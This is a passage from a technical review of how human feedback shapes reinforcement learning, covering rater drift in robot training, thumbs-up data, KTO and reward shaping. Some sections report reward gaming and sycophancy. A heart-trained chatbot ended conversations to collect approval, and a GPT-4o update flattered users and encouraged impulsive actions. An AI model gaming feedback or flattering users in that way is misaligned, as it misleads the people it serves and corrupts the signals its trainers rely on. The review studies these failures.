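4. If the rating is within three standard deviations of both piles' averages, the piles overlap too much. STEADY then moves the lowest rating in the good pile to the bad pile, and the highest in the bad pile to the good pile, unless the new rating is itself one of these extremes.

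For example, suppose the bad pile contains 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the good pile contains 6, 7, 7 and 8. STEADY adds each new rating to whichever pile leaves the larger gap between the two averages. Adding a 6 to the good pile would make the averages 3 and 6.8, while adding it to the bad pile would make them 3.6 and 7. The first gap is larger (3.8 against 3.4), so STEADY labels the rating good. If a generous rater never goes below 6, the same procedure can put a 6 or 7 in the bad pile.

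The weight depends on two shares of the pile. Let m be the share of its ratings that lie between the two piles' averages, and d the share that lie between its own average and the new rating. Then

weight = 1 + m + d, if the rating lies on the far side of its pile's average from the other pile

weight = 1 − m + d, if it lies on the near side

If the good pile has an average of 7, m might be 0.4. A rating of 9 with d = 0.3 would then have a weight of 1.7, and a rating of 6 with d = 0.2 would have a weight of 0.8. Oddly, STEADY's second formula gives more weight to a more doubtful rating. A rating of 5 is closer to the bad pile than a 6 is and has a larger d, perhaps 0.35, so its weight is 0.95.

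To test the filter, Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's feedback, then ran it ten times on the real robot. They scored the robot with a programmed reward that could range from −50 to 14.

| Feedback given to TAMER | STEADY's average lead |
|---|---|
| "Good" or "bad" from the other 45 people | 4.22 |
| The 0–10 rating minus 5 | 5.12 |
| "Good" if the rating is above 5, otherwise "bad" | 4.99 |
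| "Good" if the rating is above the average of a 20-clip sliding window, otherwise "bad" | 6.07 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The last three comparisons used the same people's ratings, so the gains came from how STEADY processed them.

These gains are not evidence that STEADY corrects for a moving standard. It never discards old ratings, so if a rater becomes more generous halfway through, the boundary between the piles moves only slowly. It is better suited to correcting for consistent differences between raters in which part of the scale they use. Such differences were a large problem in this study. On average, each person using the 0–10 scale had a significantly different pattern of ratings from 84 per cent of the others. A direct test of drift correction would check whether STEADY's labels for the two halves agree more closely than the raw ratings do.

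### GUIDE and its fifty trainers

The robot in the repeated clips did not learn. Ji and Chen studied trainers who watch an agent improve, using data from an earlier system, *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024). In that work, 50 people with no training in the algorithms or tasks taught agents to play three games. In Bowling, the agent chose where to release the ball and how to steer it. In Find Treasure, it searched a maze it could only partly see, and in Hide and Seek, it chased an opponent that moved away.

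In GUIDE, trainers gave a rating between −1 and 1 at every step by moving the mouse over a panel instead of pressing a key. GUIDE shifted the ratings back by one or two seconds, depending on the game, to allow for reaction time. It then added each rating to the game's own reward and trained the agent on the total, with a discount factor of 0.99.

Summing praise with such a high discount factor can create positive circuits, the loops of net positive reward that made far-sighted learning fail in Knox and Stone's maze. In Find Treasure and Hide and Seek, however, the agent loses 1 point at every step and the highest rating is 1, so no loop can earn a net positive reward, even if the trainer always gives the highest rating.

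After ten minutes of human feedback, the success rate in the two maze games was up to 30 percentage points higher than that of an agent that learned from the game's reward alone, and up to 50 points higher than that of a version of Deep TAMER that Zhang, Ji and colleagues had adapted to these games. In Bowling, the methods performed about equally well.

GUIDE trains a neural network to stand in for the trainer when the trainer is absent. The network treats the rating of a given action in a given situation as fixed. If a trainer rates wandering around the maze 0.6 at first and −0.4 later, the network will learn to predict about 0.1, which doesn't match the trainer's opinion at either time.

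### Comparing ratings from the same five seconds

Pref-GUIDE replaces this network with one that learns from comparisons between ratings made close together. If the trainer's reference point is b, and two pieces of behaviour have qualities q₁ and q₂, the difference between their ratings is

(q₁ − b) − (q₂ − b) = q₁ − q₂

Comparing two ratings cancels the reference point as long as it is the same for both. Ji and Chen assume it stays the same for about five seconds, or ten consecutive ratings. They compare all 45 pairs in that window, then move the window forward by one rating and repeat. Ten minutes of feedback contains 1,200 ratings and yields about 10,750 different pairs.

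Small differences may just be an unsteady hand on the mouse. Pref-GUIDE therefore treats two ratings as equal if they differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, which is 0.1 here. A rating of 0.62 beats 0.40 but ties with 0.55. The network then learns a score r for each piece of behaviour so that

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

matches the comparisons as closely as possible, with a tie counting as a probability of one half. The agent continues training with these scores in place of the trainer's ratings.

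This is the single-trainer version, Pref-GUIDE Individual. Pref-GUIDE Voting combines all 50 trainers by training a separate network for each person, then using every network to compare every pair. If 30 networks rate A higher, 10 rate A and B equal, and 10 rate B higher, the label for that pair is (30 + 0.5 × 10) / 50 = 0.7 in favour of A. A final network learns from these labels. Voting can cancel one person's lapses or peculiar taste, but it preserves any bias that most trainers share.

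The comparison method has drawbacks. It records that one rating was higher than another but not by how much. It also doesn't fix the overall level of the scores, so the limit that prevents profitable loops in GUIDE no longer holds automatically, although the 15-second limit on each attempt in the maze games keeps the damage small. The method also can't compare behaviours that never occur close together in time. At the delivery robot's junction, for example, it would help only if the robot tried different corridors within the same few seconds, or if the network could link them through similar behaviour elsewhere.

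The five-second window also has to suit how quickly trainers' standards change. If an agent's successive actions are worth 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the trainer judges each against the one before, every action after the first receives +1. Comparisons between those ratings are ties and don't show the improvement. In the three-dog experiment, two short trips were enough to change how trainers rated the third, so a reference point can probably move quite fast.

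### Results in the three games

Ji and Chen reused the 50 people's feedback and trained agents for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the other games without human input. They reported results for all 50 trainers and for the 15 who scored highest on tests of skills such as mental rotation and reaction time, because Zhang, Ji and colleagues had found that these people trained better agents.

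With the top 15, Pref-GUIDE Individual beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50, it fell slightly below GUIDE in Find Treasure. Voting did best with both groups. In the two maze games, it even outperformed a reward that experts had designed from the distance to the target and the area explored. (Bowling had no such reward to compare with.)

When Ji and Chen removed the five-second windows and compared ratings from any point in the session, the agents did noticeably worse. They also did worse without the band for ties. Both tests used only the top 15 trainers. In the voting version, simple majority labels did worse than labels that recorded the size of the majority. In Bowling, pooling everyone's comparisons to train a single network worked better than voting, but it worked worse in the two maze games.

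Voting doesn't seem to work by favouring the better trainers. The 15 people with the lowest test scores made up 30 per cent of the group, and their networks cast 29 to 30 per cent of the winning votes in each game, so those networks matched the majority vote about as often as the others did.

### Did the trainers' standards move?

Ji and Chen designed the windows for trainers who become less tolerant of exploration during a session. To test whether trainers' standards shift, they used a pretrained image network to convert each short stretch of play into a list of numbers, then plotted the stretches so that similar ones appeared close together. If trainers rated similar play consistently, neighbouring points should have had similar ratings. For most trainers they did not, although the pattern was less clear in Bowling. For one trainer, the researchers also picked out pairs of near-identical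 stretches at least 100 time steps apart and found very different ratings.

These plots show that ratings were inconsistent, but not that standards drifted. A trainer who moved the mouse carelessly, or who noticed something the plot leaves out, would produce the same scatter. Each stretch contains only three images, and the image network may ignore a small detail such as which way the agent is facing. A trainer who has watched the agent walk down the same dead end twice has a good reason to give a lower rating the second time, even if the last three images look the same.

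A better analysis would check whether disagreement between ratings of similar stretches of behavior grows with the time between them. If standards drift, two matching stretches ten seconds apart should get more similar ratings than two eight minutes apart, and ratings of exploration in particular should fall over time. If the ratings are merely noisy, the time between stretches shouldn't matter.

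The drop in performance without the windows is stronger evidence, because it shows that ratings given close together are more useful to compare than ratings given far apart. But this might be true even if the trainer's standard never changed, since two ratings from the same five seconds usually come from the same attempt in the same maze and so judge similar situations. Pref-GUIDE may therefore work well even if its explanation is wrong. The repeated clips are clearer evidence that people change how they rate, although the task was simpler and the robot's behaviour never improved.

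### Why one sliding window failed and the other helped

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether it helps to compare ratings with nearby ones. In the robot study, comparing each rating with a 20-clip average was the weakest method, even though Yu and colleagues had chosen the best window size from a range of 1 to 200. Pref-GUIDE also compares ratings with their neighbours, and it improved on GUIDE in most cases.

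What the learner does with the window probably matters most. The sliding average produces a verdict of good or bad, while Pref-GUIDE produces only an order. Consider two short windows from the robot study, one in which the arm is heading for the button and one in which it is going astray:

| Ratings in the window | Labels from the sliding average | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 9, 8 | 9 is good, 8 is bad | 9 is better than 8 |
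| 3, 2, 3, 2 | 3 is good, 2 is bad | 3 is better than 2 |

TAMER wrongly learns from the labels that a movement rated 3 is better than one rated 8. The comparisons don't determine which of the two is better, so a learner can fit the comparisons from both windows without making that mistake.

The robot study probably had long stretches of good or bad behaviour. Its 100 clips came from six attempts, so a window of 20 clips covered about one attempt and lasted a minute. During a successful attempt, the average would be high and the method would punish many good movements. It also counted a rating equal to the average as bad, so if a rater gave every movement in a good attempt the same high score, the method would punish all of them, whereas Pref-GUIDE would record ties.

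A local standard was also less useful in the robot study, because the robot was no better at the end than at the beginning and raters had little reason to demand more of it. Many people's averages moved by half a point or more, but removing such a small shift with a window isn't worthwhile if the window also removes most of the difference between a good attempt and a bad one. In the games, the agents improved as people watched, and Ji and Chen could tolerate losing some information about absolute quality because the agents had also learned from the game's own reward.

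Nobody has run both methods on the same data, so this account is partly a guess. The robot clips would make a good test. A researcher could turn their 0–10 ratings into comparisons and check whether the comparisons agree between the first and second viewing better than labels from the sliding average do.

### R4 and rating scales that change

A third approach keeps ratings from the whole session but uses only their order. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduced R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL), which learns a reward function from ratings of longer clips. At each step, R4 takes one clip from every rating class, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and adds up the reward it currently predicts for each clip. It then ranks the clips by these totals and adjusts the reward function to reduce the squared difference between rank and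 rating.

Suppose three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and R4 ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The error is (1² + 0² + 1²) / 3, or about 0.67, and it falls to 0 when the order is right. R4 uses a smooth version of ranking so that small changes in the reward function change the error. RbRL, an earlier method for learning from ratings, pulls the totals for all the clips in a class towards the same value, whereas R4 lets them differ as long as the classes stay in order.

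R4 also allows the classes to change. Early in training, when most behaviour is poor, a rater can use several classes to separate the bad from the very bad. Once the agent improves, R4 merges these classes and can add new ones at the top. Kharyal and colleagues relate this to how people recalibrate their standards over time.

The R4 experiments used changing rating classes only with a simulated teacher, which graded clips by the task's true reward. For a simulated robot learning to walk, the teacher divided scores below 100 into eight classes for the first 40 ratings and into three afterwards. R4 matched or beat four other methods on six tasks with this kind of feedback, and learned significantly faster than all of them on three. But none of the tests kept the classes fixed while leaving the rest of R4 unchanged, so it is unclear whether changing them helped.

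When a simulated teacher changes its rating scale, the algorithm receives the mapping from old classes to new ones. A person whose standard rises provides no such mapping, because they keep using the word "good" but mean something else by it.

Kharyal and colleagues let eight people choose their own rating scales. The raters used between 4 and 12 classes and could add one if they saw something worse than anything before. Seven rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, and six rated clips of a one-legged hopping robot. For each person and task, the researchers trained agents on 100 ratings. R4 did significantly better than RbRL on both tasks. On the hopper task, R4's average score was 1,410 and RbRL's was 724.

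This is good evidence that R4 can handle raters who use different scales. It is little evidence about drift, because the clips came from a fixed collection and raters could first practise on as many as they liked, which would help them settle on a standard. The study also didn't compare ratings of the same clip at different times. Seven of the eight raters had a background in computing, so other people might find it harder to build their own scale.

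Kharyal and colleagues also analyse the effect of errors in ratings. R4 can still recover the right order if better clips have higher ratings on average, which is usually still true when the mistakes are random. In one test, R4 did about as well with 80 per cent of the ratings off by one class as RbRL did with 10 per cent.

The condition can fail when the trainer's standard rises with the agent's ability. If a trainer expects quality 2 early on, a clip of quality 4 gets +2. If the trainer later expects quality 6, a clip of quality 7 gets only +1. R4 would rank the early clip higher, and would do so with higher confidence as more ratings of the same kind were collected. Pref-GUIDE avoids this error by never comparing the two clips directly.

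### Unchanged items as a yardstick

Designers can also use repeated items to correct ratings. If people rate an unchanged item half a point higher than before, a designer can subtract half a point from their other new ratings. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tried this with 63 scientists, who scored research ideas from 0 to 10 in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, each scientist saw six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea that stayed the same.

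Between the rounds, the researchers used the scientists' first ratings to tune the system that selected the AI ideas. Scores for the selected ideas rose by 0.29 points, but the score for the unchanged idea rose by 0.44. After subtracting the change in each scientist's rating of the unchanged idea, Zhang, Wang and Chen found no improvement and concluded that the gain from tuning had been temporary.

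The data don't support such a firm conclusion. The rise in the unchanged idea's score was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and the corrected result was compatible with anything from a fall of 0.77 to a rise of 0.45. One repeated item per person is also an unreliable measure. The researchers estimated that an individual's score had to change by about 4.4 points before they could be confident that the person's opinion had changed. A robot trainer would face the same difficulty, even with 20 repeated clips. Judging by how often raters in the repeated-clip study agreed with themselves, the average change across those clips would have a standard error of about half a point.

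The method works much better with enough people. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed language models. Voters can pick the better answer, declare a tie or mark both as bad. The study included only models whose versions stayed fixed between May 2023 and August 2024.

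For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, from an average of about 17 per cent. Individual voters also cast these votes more often than they had earlier. But when voters in 2024 chose between the answers, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

Chen and colleagues then used other pairs of models to estimate the monthly drift and subtracted it. For the 18 models with enough votes, this reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

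The voters became harsher, whereas most people in the robot study became more positive. A moving reference point could explain both changes, since language models improved rapidly during those months and the robot kept failing half its attempts. But the voting data doesn't show what else each person had been using, and voters may have become better at spotting flaws. Their questions may also have become harder in ways the researchers couldn't measure without the text.

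Voters' standards on Chatbot Arena seem to have changed slowly. Seeing strong models in one comparison did not make people harsher in the next, and people who first voted in 2024 were already harsher than those who first voted in 2023. Local comparison works well when standards change slowly, but they may change faster for someone watching a single agent learn.

### Comparisons can change too

Comparisons cancel a shift only if it affects both options equally. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 choices between pairs of chatbot responses after three days. They preferred the same response only 68 per cent of the time, and were less consistent when they had originally found one response just slightly better. Pref-GUIDE treats small differences between ratings as ties, but its threshold of five per cent of the scale may be too low for some raters and too high for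 others. Ji and Chen suggest setting it for each person during a warm-up.

Ratings of separate items can also be inconsistent. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the typical rater in PRISM, a collection of human ratings of chatbot responses, gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. Some of these differences may be justified, because similar prompts are not identical.

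A change in what a person values is harder to correct than a change in how strict they are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that long periods of stressful work could change which of two responses a rater prefers, and that the effect would not average out if many raters worked under the same conditions. They propose tests for this effect but have not yet shown that it occurs. If a tired rater starts to prefer a comforting answer to an accurate one, even a comparison made within five seconds will record the new preference.

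## Thumbs up and thumbs down for language models

Many chat assistants have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Rating is optional, so the answers people rate may differ from the ones they ignore. Like the people who train robots, users may also judge an answer partly against what they expected. A company that trains a model on these ratings usually doesn't know why someone chose to rate an answer or what they expected of it.

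### Who presses the button

The published share of positive feedback varies widely. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, report that 75.7 per cent of users' ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude were thumbs-up in October 2024, and 73.4 per cent in November. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) counted 407 upvotes and 283 downvotes on an AI system's comments on research papers.

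When people react in writing, they criticize much more often than they praise. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied the messages that 372 Google developers sent to a coding assistant.

| Feedback | Positive share of all reactions | How often people reacted |
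|---|---|---|
| Thumbs on Claude, October 2024 | 76% | Not reported |
| Votes on AI review comments | 59% | 2.5% of comments |
| Developers' written replies | About 13% | About 8% of messages |
| WildChat follow-ups | About 6% | About 18% of messages |

Nam and colleagues suggest that developers often have to describe a problem to get a better answer but don't need to praise a good one, whereas a thumbs-up takes no more effort than a thumbs-down. The products and users also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the form of the feedback. The Google developers could also use thumbs, but did so for only 0.6 per cent of turns.

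The formula for Sophie's trainers shows how much the choice to rate can matter. If people rate answers correctly and are equally likely to rate good and bad ones, 76 per cent thumbs-up means 76 per cent of the answers were good. If they are half as likely to rate a good answer as a bad one, the same thumbs-up share means 86 per cent were good. If they are twice as likely, it means 61 per cent were.

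None of these studies measured users' expectations. Rising expectations could explain the small drop in Claude's ratings between October and November, but so could harder questions or a different mix of raters. The Chatbot Arena votes, which grew harsher towards models that had not changed, are better evidence that users' standards shift.

### Training a chatbot on hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a language model at Meta on one kind of approval, the heart that users of the company's chatbot can add to an answer. About one answer in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a second model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get one. They labelled answers with a heart 1 and all others 0, so not getting a heart counted against an answer.

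Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts. Han and colleagues then used the predictor as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on live users, with a million prompts per version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
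|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 answers instead of 100. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the model gained these hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but the scores they report for both fell.

The goodbyes resulted from when people chose to rate. Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation to rate the whole conversation rather than the last answer, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version learned to end conversations for no reason, and repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

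Users' approval also depends on whether the chatbot does what they ask, even when it should refuse. The heart predictor gave low scores to some justified refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped. *WildReward* also describes users criticising correct refusals. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that some users in chat logs praised a model for going along with a harmful request.

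In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives one piece of feedback per task, then retries the task on its own and scores its attempts in light of that feedback. It compares these attempts only with each other, because comparing them with the original would mix the user's scale with the agent's. If a generous user gave 0.9 to work that the agent would score 0.6, the original attempt would look better than an equally good retry. A program simulated the user in these experiments, so they don't show how well the method works when real people give generous scores.

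### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a way to train a language model directly on answers labelled "desirable" or "undesirable", such as those with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. They based the method on prospect theory and its idea of a reference point.

KTO starts with a copy of the model, which stays fixed during training. For a prompt x and an answer y, it calculates

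r = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the fixed copy does. If training has doubled the probability, r is log 2, or about 0.69. If it has halved the probability, r is −0.69.

The reference term, z₀, is the average of r over the answers that the model in training would give. This average is called the KL divergence, and it measures how far the model has moved from the copy. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

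λ_D [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] for a desirable answer

λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] for an undesirable answer

Here σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. β, usually about 0.1, sets how quickly the curve levels off, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights for desirable and undesirable answers. Training reduces the loss by making desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

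Calculating z₀ exactly would require generating many new answers, which is slow. KTO instead takes a small batch of examples, pairs each prompt with the answer to a different prompt, and averages r over these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, KTO uses 0.

### Nine thumbs-up for every thumbs-down

Suppose a company has 9,000 answers with a thumbs-up and 1,000 with a thumbs-down. With equal weights, the thumbs-up answers would dominate training. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

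λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) is between 1 and 1.5

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable answers. If λ_D is 1, λ_U should therefore be between 6 and 9. On data from three collections of human feedback, they got the best results with a ratio of 4 to 3, whichever class was smaller, which here gives λ_U = 6.75. On a fourth collection, a ratio of 1 to 1 worked best. They suggest going below 1 when avoiding bad answers matters most, as in preventing toxic language.

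At the start of training, r and z₀ are both 0, so the slope of the loss gives each example a pull of βλ/4 on the model. The total pulls below use β = 0.1.

| | 9,000 thumbs-up | 1,000 thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 225 | 25 |
| λ_D = 1, λ_U = 6.75 | 225 | 169 |

The weights correct for the number of labels in each class, but not for wrong labels. If generous users gave a thumbs-up to 2,000 poor answers, KTO still trains the model to make all 2,000 more likely. A mistaken thumbs-down also becomes more harmful, because one user's complaint about a justified refusal now counts as much as 6.75 thumbs-up.

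The company would also choose the same weights if its users were perfectly fair and 90 per cent of the answers were good, because the calculation doesn't depend on why there are so many thumbs-up. Answers that nobody rated aren't in the data.

### A reference point taken from the model

KTO calculates z₀ from the model it is training, so z₀ doesn't measure what users expected. Every training run starts with z₀ at 0, whatever users thought of the assistant, and all users whose ratings are in the same batch share the same value.

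z₀ also differs from a trainer's reference point, which can turn praise into blame. In KTO, the label alone decides whether an answer becomes more or less likely, and z₀ affects only the size of the change. The change is largest when r equals z₀ and shrinks as the gap between them grows. With β = 0.1, a gap of 30 in either direction reduces it to less than a fifth of its maximum. This can protect the model from wrong labels that conflict strongly with what it has learned, but Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that KTO may also ignore important answers that are hard to learn from.

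Suppose two users see the same mediocre answer. One expected nonsense and gives it a thumbs-up, while the other expected an expert's answer and gives it a thumbs-down. KTO receives two contradictory labels and no information showing that the users agree about the answer's quality.

The recommended weights also differ from those in prospect theory. In Tversky and Kahneman's gambling experiments, the typical person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. KTO's recommended range gives desirable answers at least as much weight as undesirable ones, after adjusting for the number of each. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose this range because it produced better models, and they write that the theory's curve for gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text.

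### How well KTO worked

The 2024 tests mainly compared KTO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method that learns from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. In one test, replacing DPO with KTO raised a model's score on school mathematics problems from 40 to 53.5 per cent. Human judges preferred the KTO model's answers to a dataset's reference answers 73 per cent of the time, and the DPO model's answers 62 per cent of the time, over 214 comparisons each.

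Removing z₀ lowered the mathematics score to 49.5 per cent and a general reasoning score from 52.6 to 49. The term seems to help training, at least for that model and dataset. But this can't confirm a theory of how people rate answers, especially since nobody measured the raters' expectations.

Most of Ethayarajh and colleagues' training data didn't come from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, either. They took pairs of answers and labelled the preferred one desirable and the other undesirable, an assumption they call naive. The better of two bad answers would count as desirable. In their best-known test of unbalanced data, they discarded up to 90 per cent of the desirable answers and their method still beat DPO, but an assistant with mostly positive ratings has the opposite imbalance.

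Other researchers have since adapted the method. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) extended it to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) built on it to make reasoning models more factual. These adaptations show that the loss is useful beyond chat, but not that it would still beat the best methods for training a chat assistant.

Results with feedback from real conversations are less encouraging. Liu and colleagues found that training a model towards answers that users had praised in writing, and away from those they had criticised, could make the model worse. Also using the content of the criticism helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

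### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). The model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a longer account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

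OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI therefore blamed the thumbs reward for only part of the problem. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures for the weight of the thumbs reward or for how the model behaved without it.

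The same kind of feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's trials with small groups of users track thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. These trials had looked good, although a trial based on what users like will not detect flattery if they like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the positive trial results.

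### Generous ratings and agreeable answers

Flattery is different from positivity bias, though the two are easy to confuse. A model can learn to flatter even when the people rating it rarely praise it. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan, and it can reply with accurate criticism or unfounded praise. The table shows how often four hypothetical groups of users would give each reply a thumbs-up.

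| Users | Accurate criticism | Unfounded praise | What the model learns to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 60% | 30% | Criticism |
| Generous with everything | 85% | 55% | Criticism |
| Fond of agreement | 50% | 75% | Praise |
| Strict, but fond of agreement | 15% | 40% | Praise |

The generous users add 25 points to both replies, so the better one still scores higher. Generosity can hide the difference if nearly everything gets a thumbs-up, but it doesn't favor flattery in particular. The strict users give few thumbs-up but still teach the model to flatter. Subtracting each user's average rating or changing KTO's weights would correct for generosity but not for the preference for agreement.

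Sharma and colleagues found signs of such a preference in users' ratings of Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming an unfounded suspicion or telling the user exactly what to do. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. But when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, ratings were well below average.

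This is better evidence of a preference for agreement than a high overall share of thumbs-up would be, because it compares different kinds of conversation. However, users chose which conversations to rate, and we don't know how the same users would have rated a less agreeable answer to the same message. An experimenter could test for this preference by randomly giving users either accurate criticism or unfounded praise and asking all of them for a rating. Asking users beforehand how good they expect the answer to be would also show whether expectations affect the ratings.

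## What each reading infers from the same biased trainer

Suppose a robot is in a corridor with three cells and a goal just beyond cell 3. It can move left or right, each step gives a reward of −1, and the attempt ends at the goal. Moving left in cell 1 leaves the robot where it is, with the same reward of −1. Rewards are not discounted, and the best policy is to keep moving right. The corridor is small enough that we can calculate exactly what feedback a trainer would give, distort it, and see what each algorithm learns from it.

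### Deriving the feedback

If the robot moves left or right at random, with equal probability, the value of each cell is the cost of one step plus the average value of the two places it might reach:

V(1) = −1 + ½V(1) + ½V(2)

V(2) = −1 + ½V(1) + ½V(3)

V(3) = −1 + ½V(2) + ½ × 0

The first equation gives V(1) = V(2) − 2. Putting that into the second gives V(2) = V(3) − 4, and the third then gives V(3) = −6. The robot therefore needs 6 steps on average from cell 3, 10 from cell 2 and 12 from cell 1.

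Moving right from cell 2 gives a reward of −1 and leads to cell 3, which has a value of −6, so the move's Q value is −1 − 6 = −7. Cell 2 has a value of −10, so the move's advantage is −7 − (−10) = +3. An optimal robot needs 3, 2 and 1 steps from cells 1, 2 and 3, so for it the same move has an advantage of −1 − 1 − (−2) = 0. The table gives the advantage of every move for both robots.

| Cell | Random robot: V | Right | Left | Optimal robot: V | Right | Left |
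|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12 | +1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | +3 | −3 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | −6 | +5 | −5 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

### Halving the blame

Suppose the trainer watches the random robot and reports these advantages, but halves the negative ones. Moving right still earns +1, +3 and +5, while moving left now earns −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5.

A learner that adds up feedback will find the loop between cells 2 and 3. Going right from cell 2 and then left from cell 3 earns 3 − 2.5 = +0.5. With a fair trainer, it would earn 3 − 5 = −2. The robot can repeat the loop without limit, so it never goes to the goal.

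As in Knox and Stone's maze, a lower discount factor helps. Here the robot starts to loop at roughly 0.96.

The bias does not affect the other three readings. TAMER compares +3 with −1.5 in cell 2 and moves right, as it does in the other cells. A learner that treats feedback as right-or-wrong labels ignores the size of the feedback, so halving the blame does not change what it learns. COACH, without an eligibility trace, makes moving right more likely in every cell, because that move always receives higher feedback than the alternative.

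The loop earns a net positive reward only as long as the learner relies on ratings of the random robot. Suppose the robot has begun to loop and goes right from cell 3 only one time in ten. V is then −20 in cell 2 and −19 in cell 3. Moving right from cell 2 is now the robot's habit, so it earns 0. Moving left from cell 3 earns −2, or −1 after halving, and going to the goal earns +18. A trainer who kept reporting advantages would therefore make the loop's total reward negative, provided the learner replaced its old ratings. Real trainers may not do this, since most people in the garden experiments kept praising correct steps while their dog walked in circles.

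### Feedback from two stages

Stored feedback will usually include some from early in training and some from later. The table shows the total for one round trip between cells 2 and 3.

| Ratings used | Fair trainer | Trainer who halves blame |
|---|---|---|
| Random robot only | −2 | +0.5 |
| Average of both stages | −2 | −0.25 |
| Optimal robot only | −2 | −1 |

Every row has the same corridor and a trainer who halves blame, but the inferred reward makes looping attractive in one row and unattractive in the others. The learner loops if more than two-thirds of the weight is on ratings of the random robot.

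The table assumes that the designer has ratings of both moves from both stages. But an optimal robot never moves left, so the later feedback would all be about moving right. If the robot visited each cell equally often in the two stages, the average rating for moving right from cell 2 would be 1, because two-thirds of the ratings would be 0s from the later stage. Moving left from cell 3 would keep its early rating of −5. Even with a fair trainer, the loop would appear to carry a penalty of 4 instead of 2. That error does no harm in this corridor, but the learner has still inferred the wrong penalty from accurate feedback.

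### Which progress rewards are safe

It may seem surprising that a learner can safely add up a fair trainer's advantages at all, since they include so much praise. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a theorem that explains it. They considered a designer who gives an agent extra reward to guide it, and asked which extras leave the best policy unchanged. The answer is any extra of the form

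F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, assigns a number to each state, s is the state the agent leaves and s′ is the one it reaches. Without discounting, the extras along a route add up to the potential of the last state minus that of the first, because everything in between cancels. Around a loop they add up to zero, so the agent can't profit from going round.

The random robot's V can serve as the potential. Moving from cell 2 to cell 3 then adds −6 − (−10) = 4 to the step's reward of −1, for a total of +3, which equals the advantage. Walking from cell 1 to the goal earns 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, which is 12 more than the true total of −3. Every other route from cell 1 to the goal also gains 12, so the fair trainer's praise doesn't change how the routes rank. The same is true of advantages measured against any other fixed policy, as long as V is finite and 0 at the goal.

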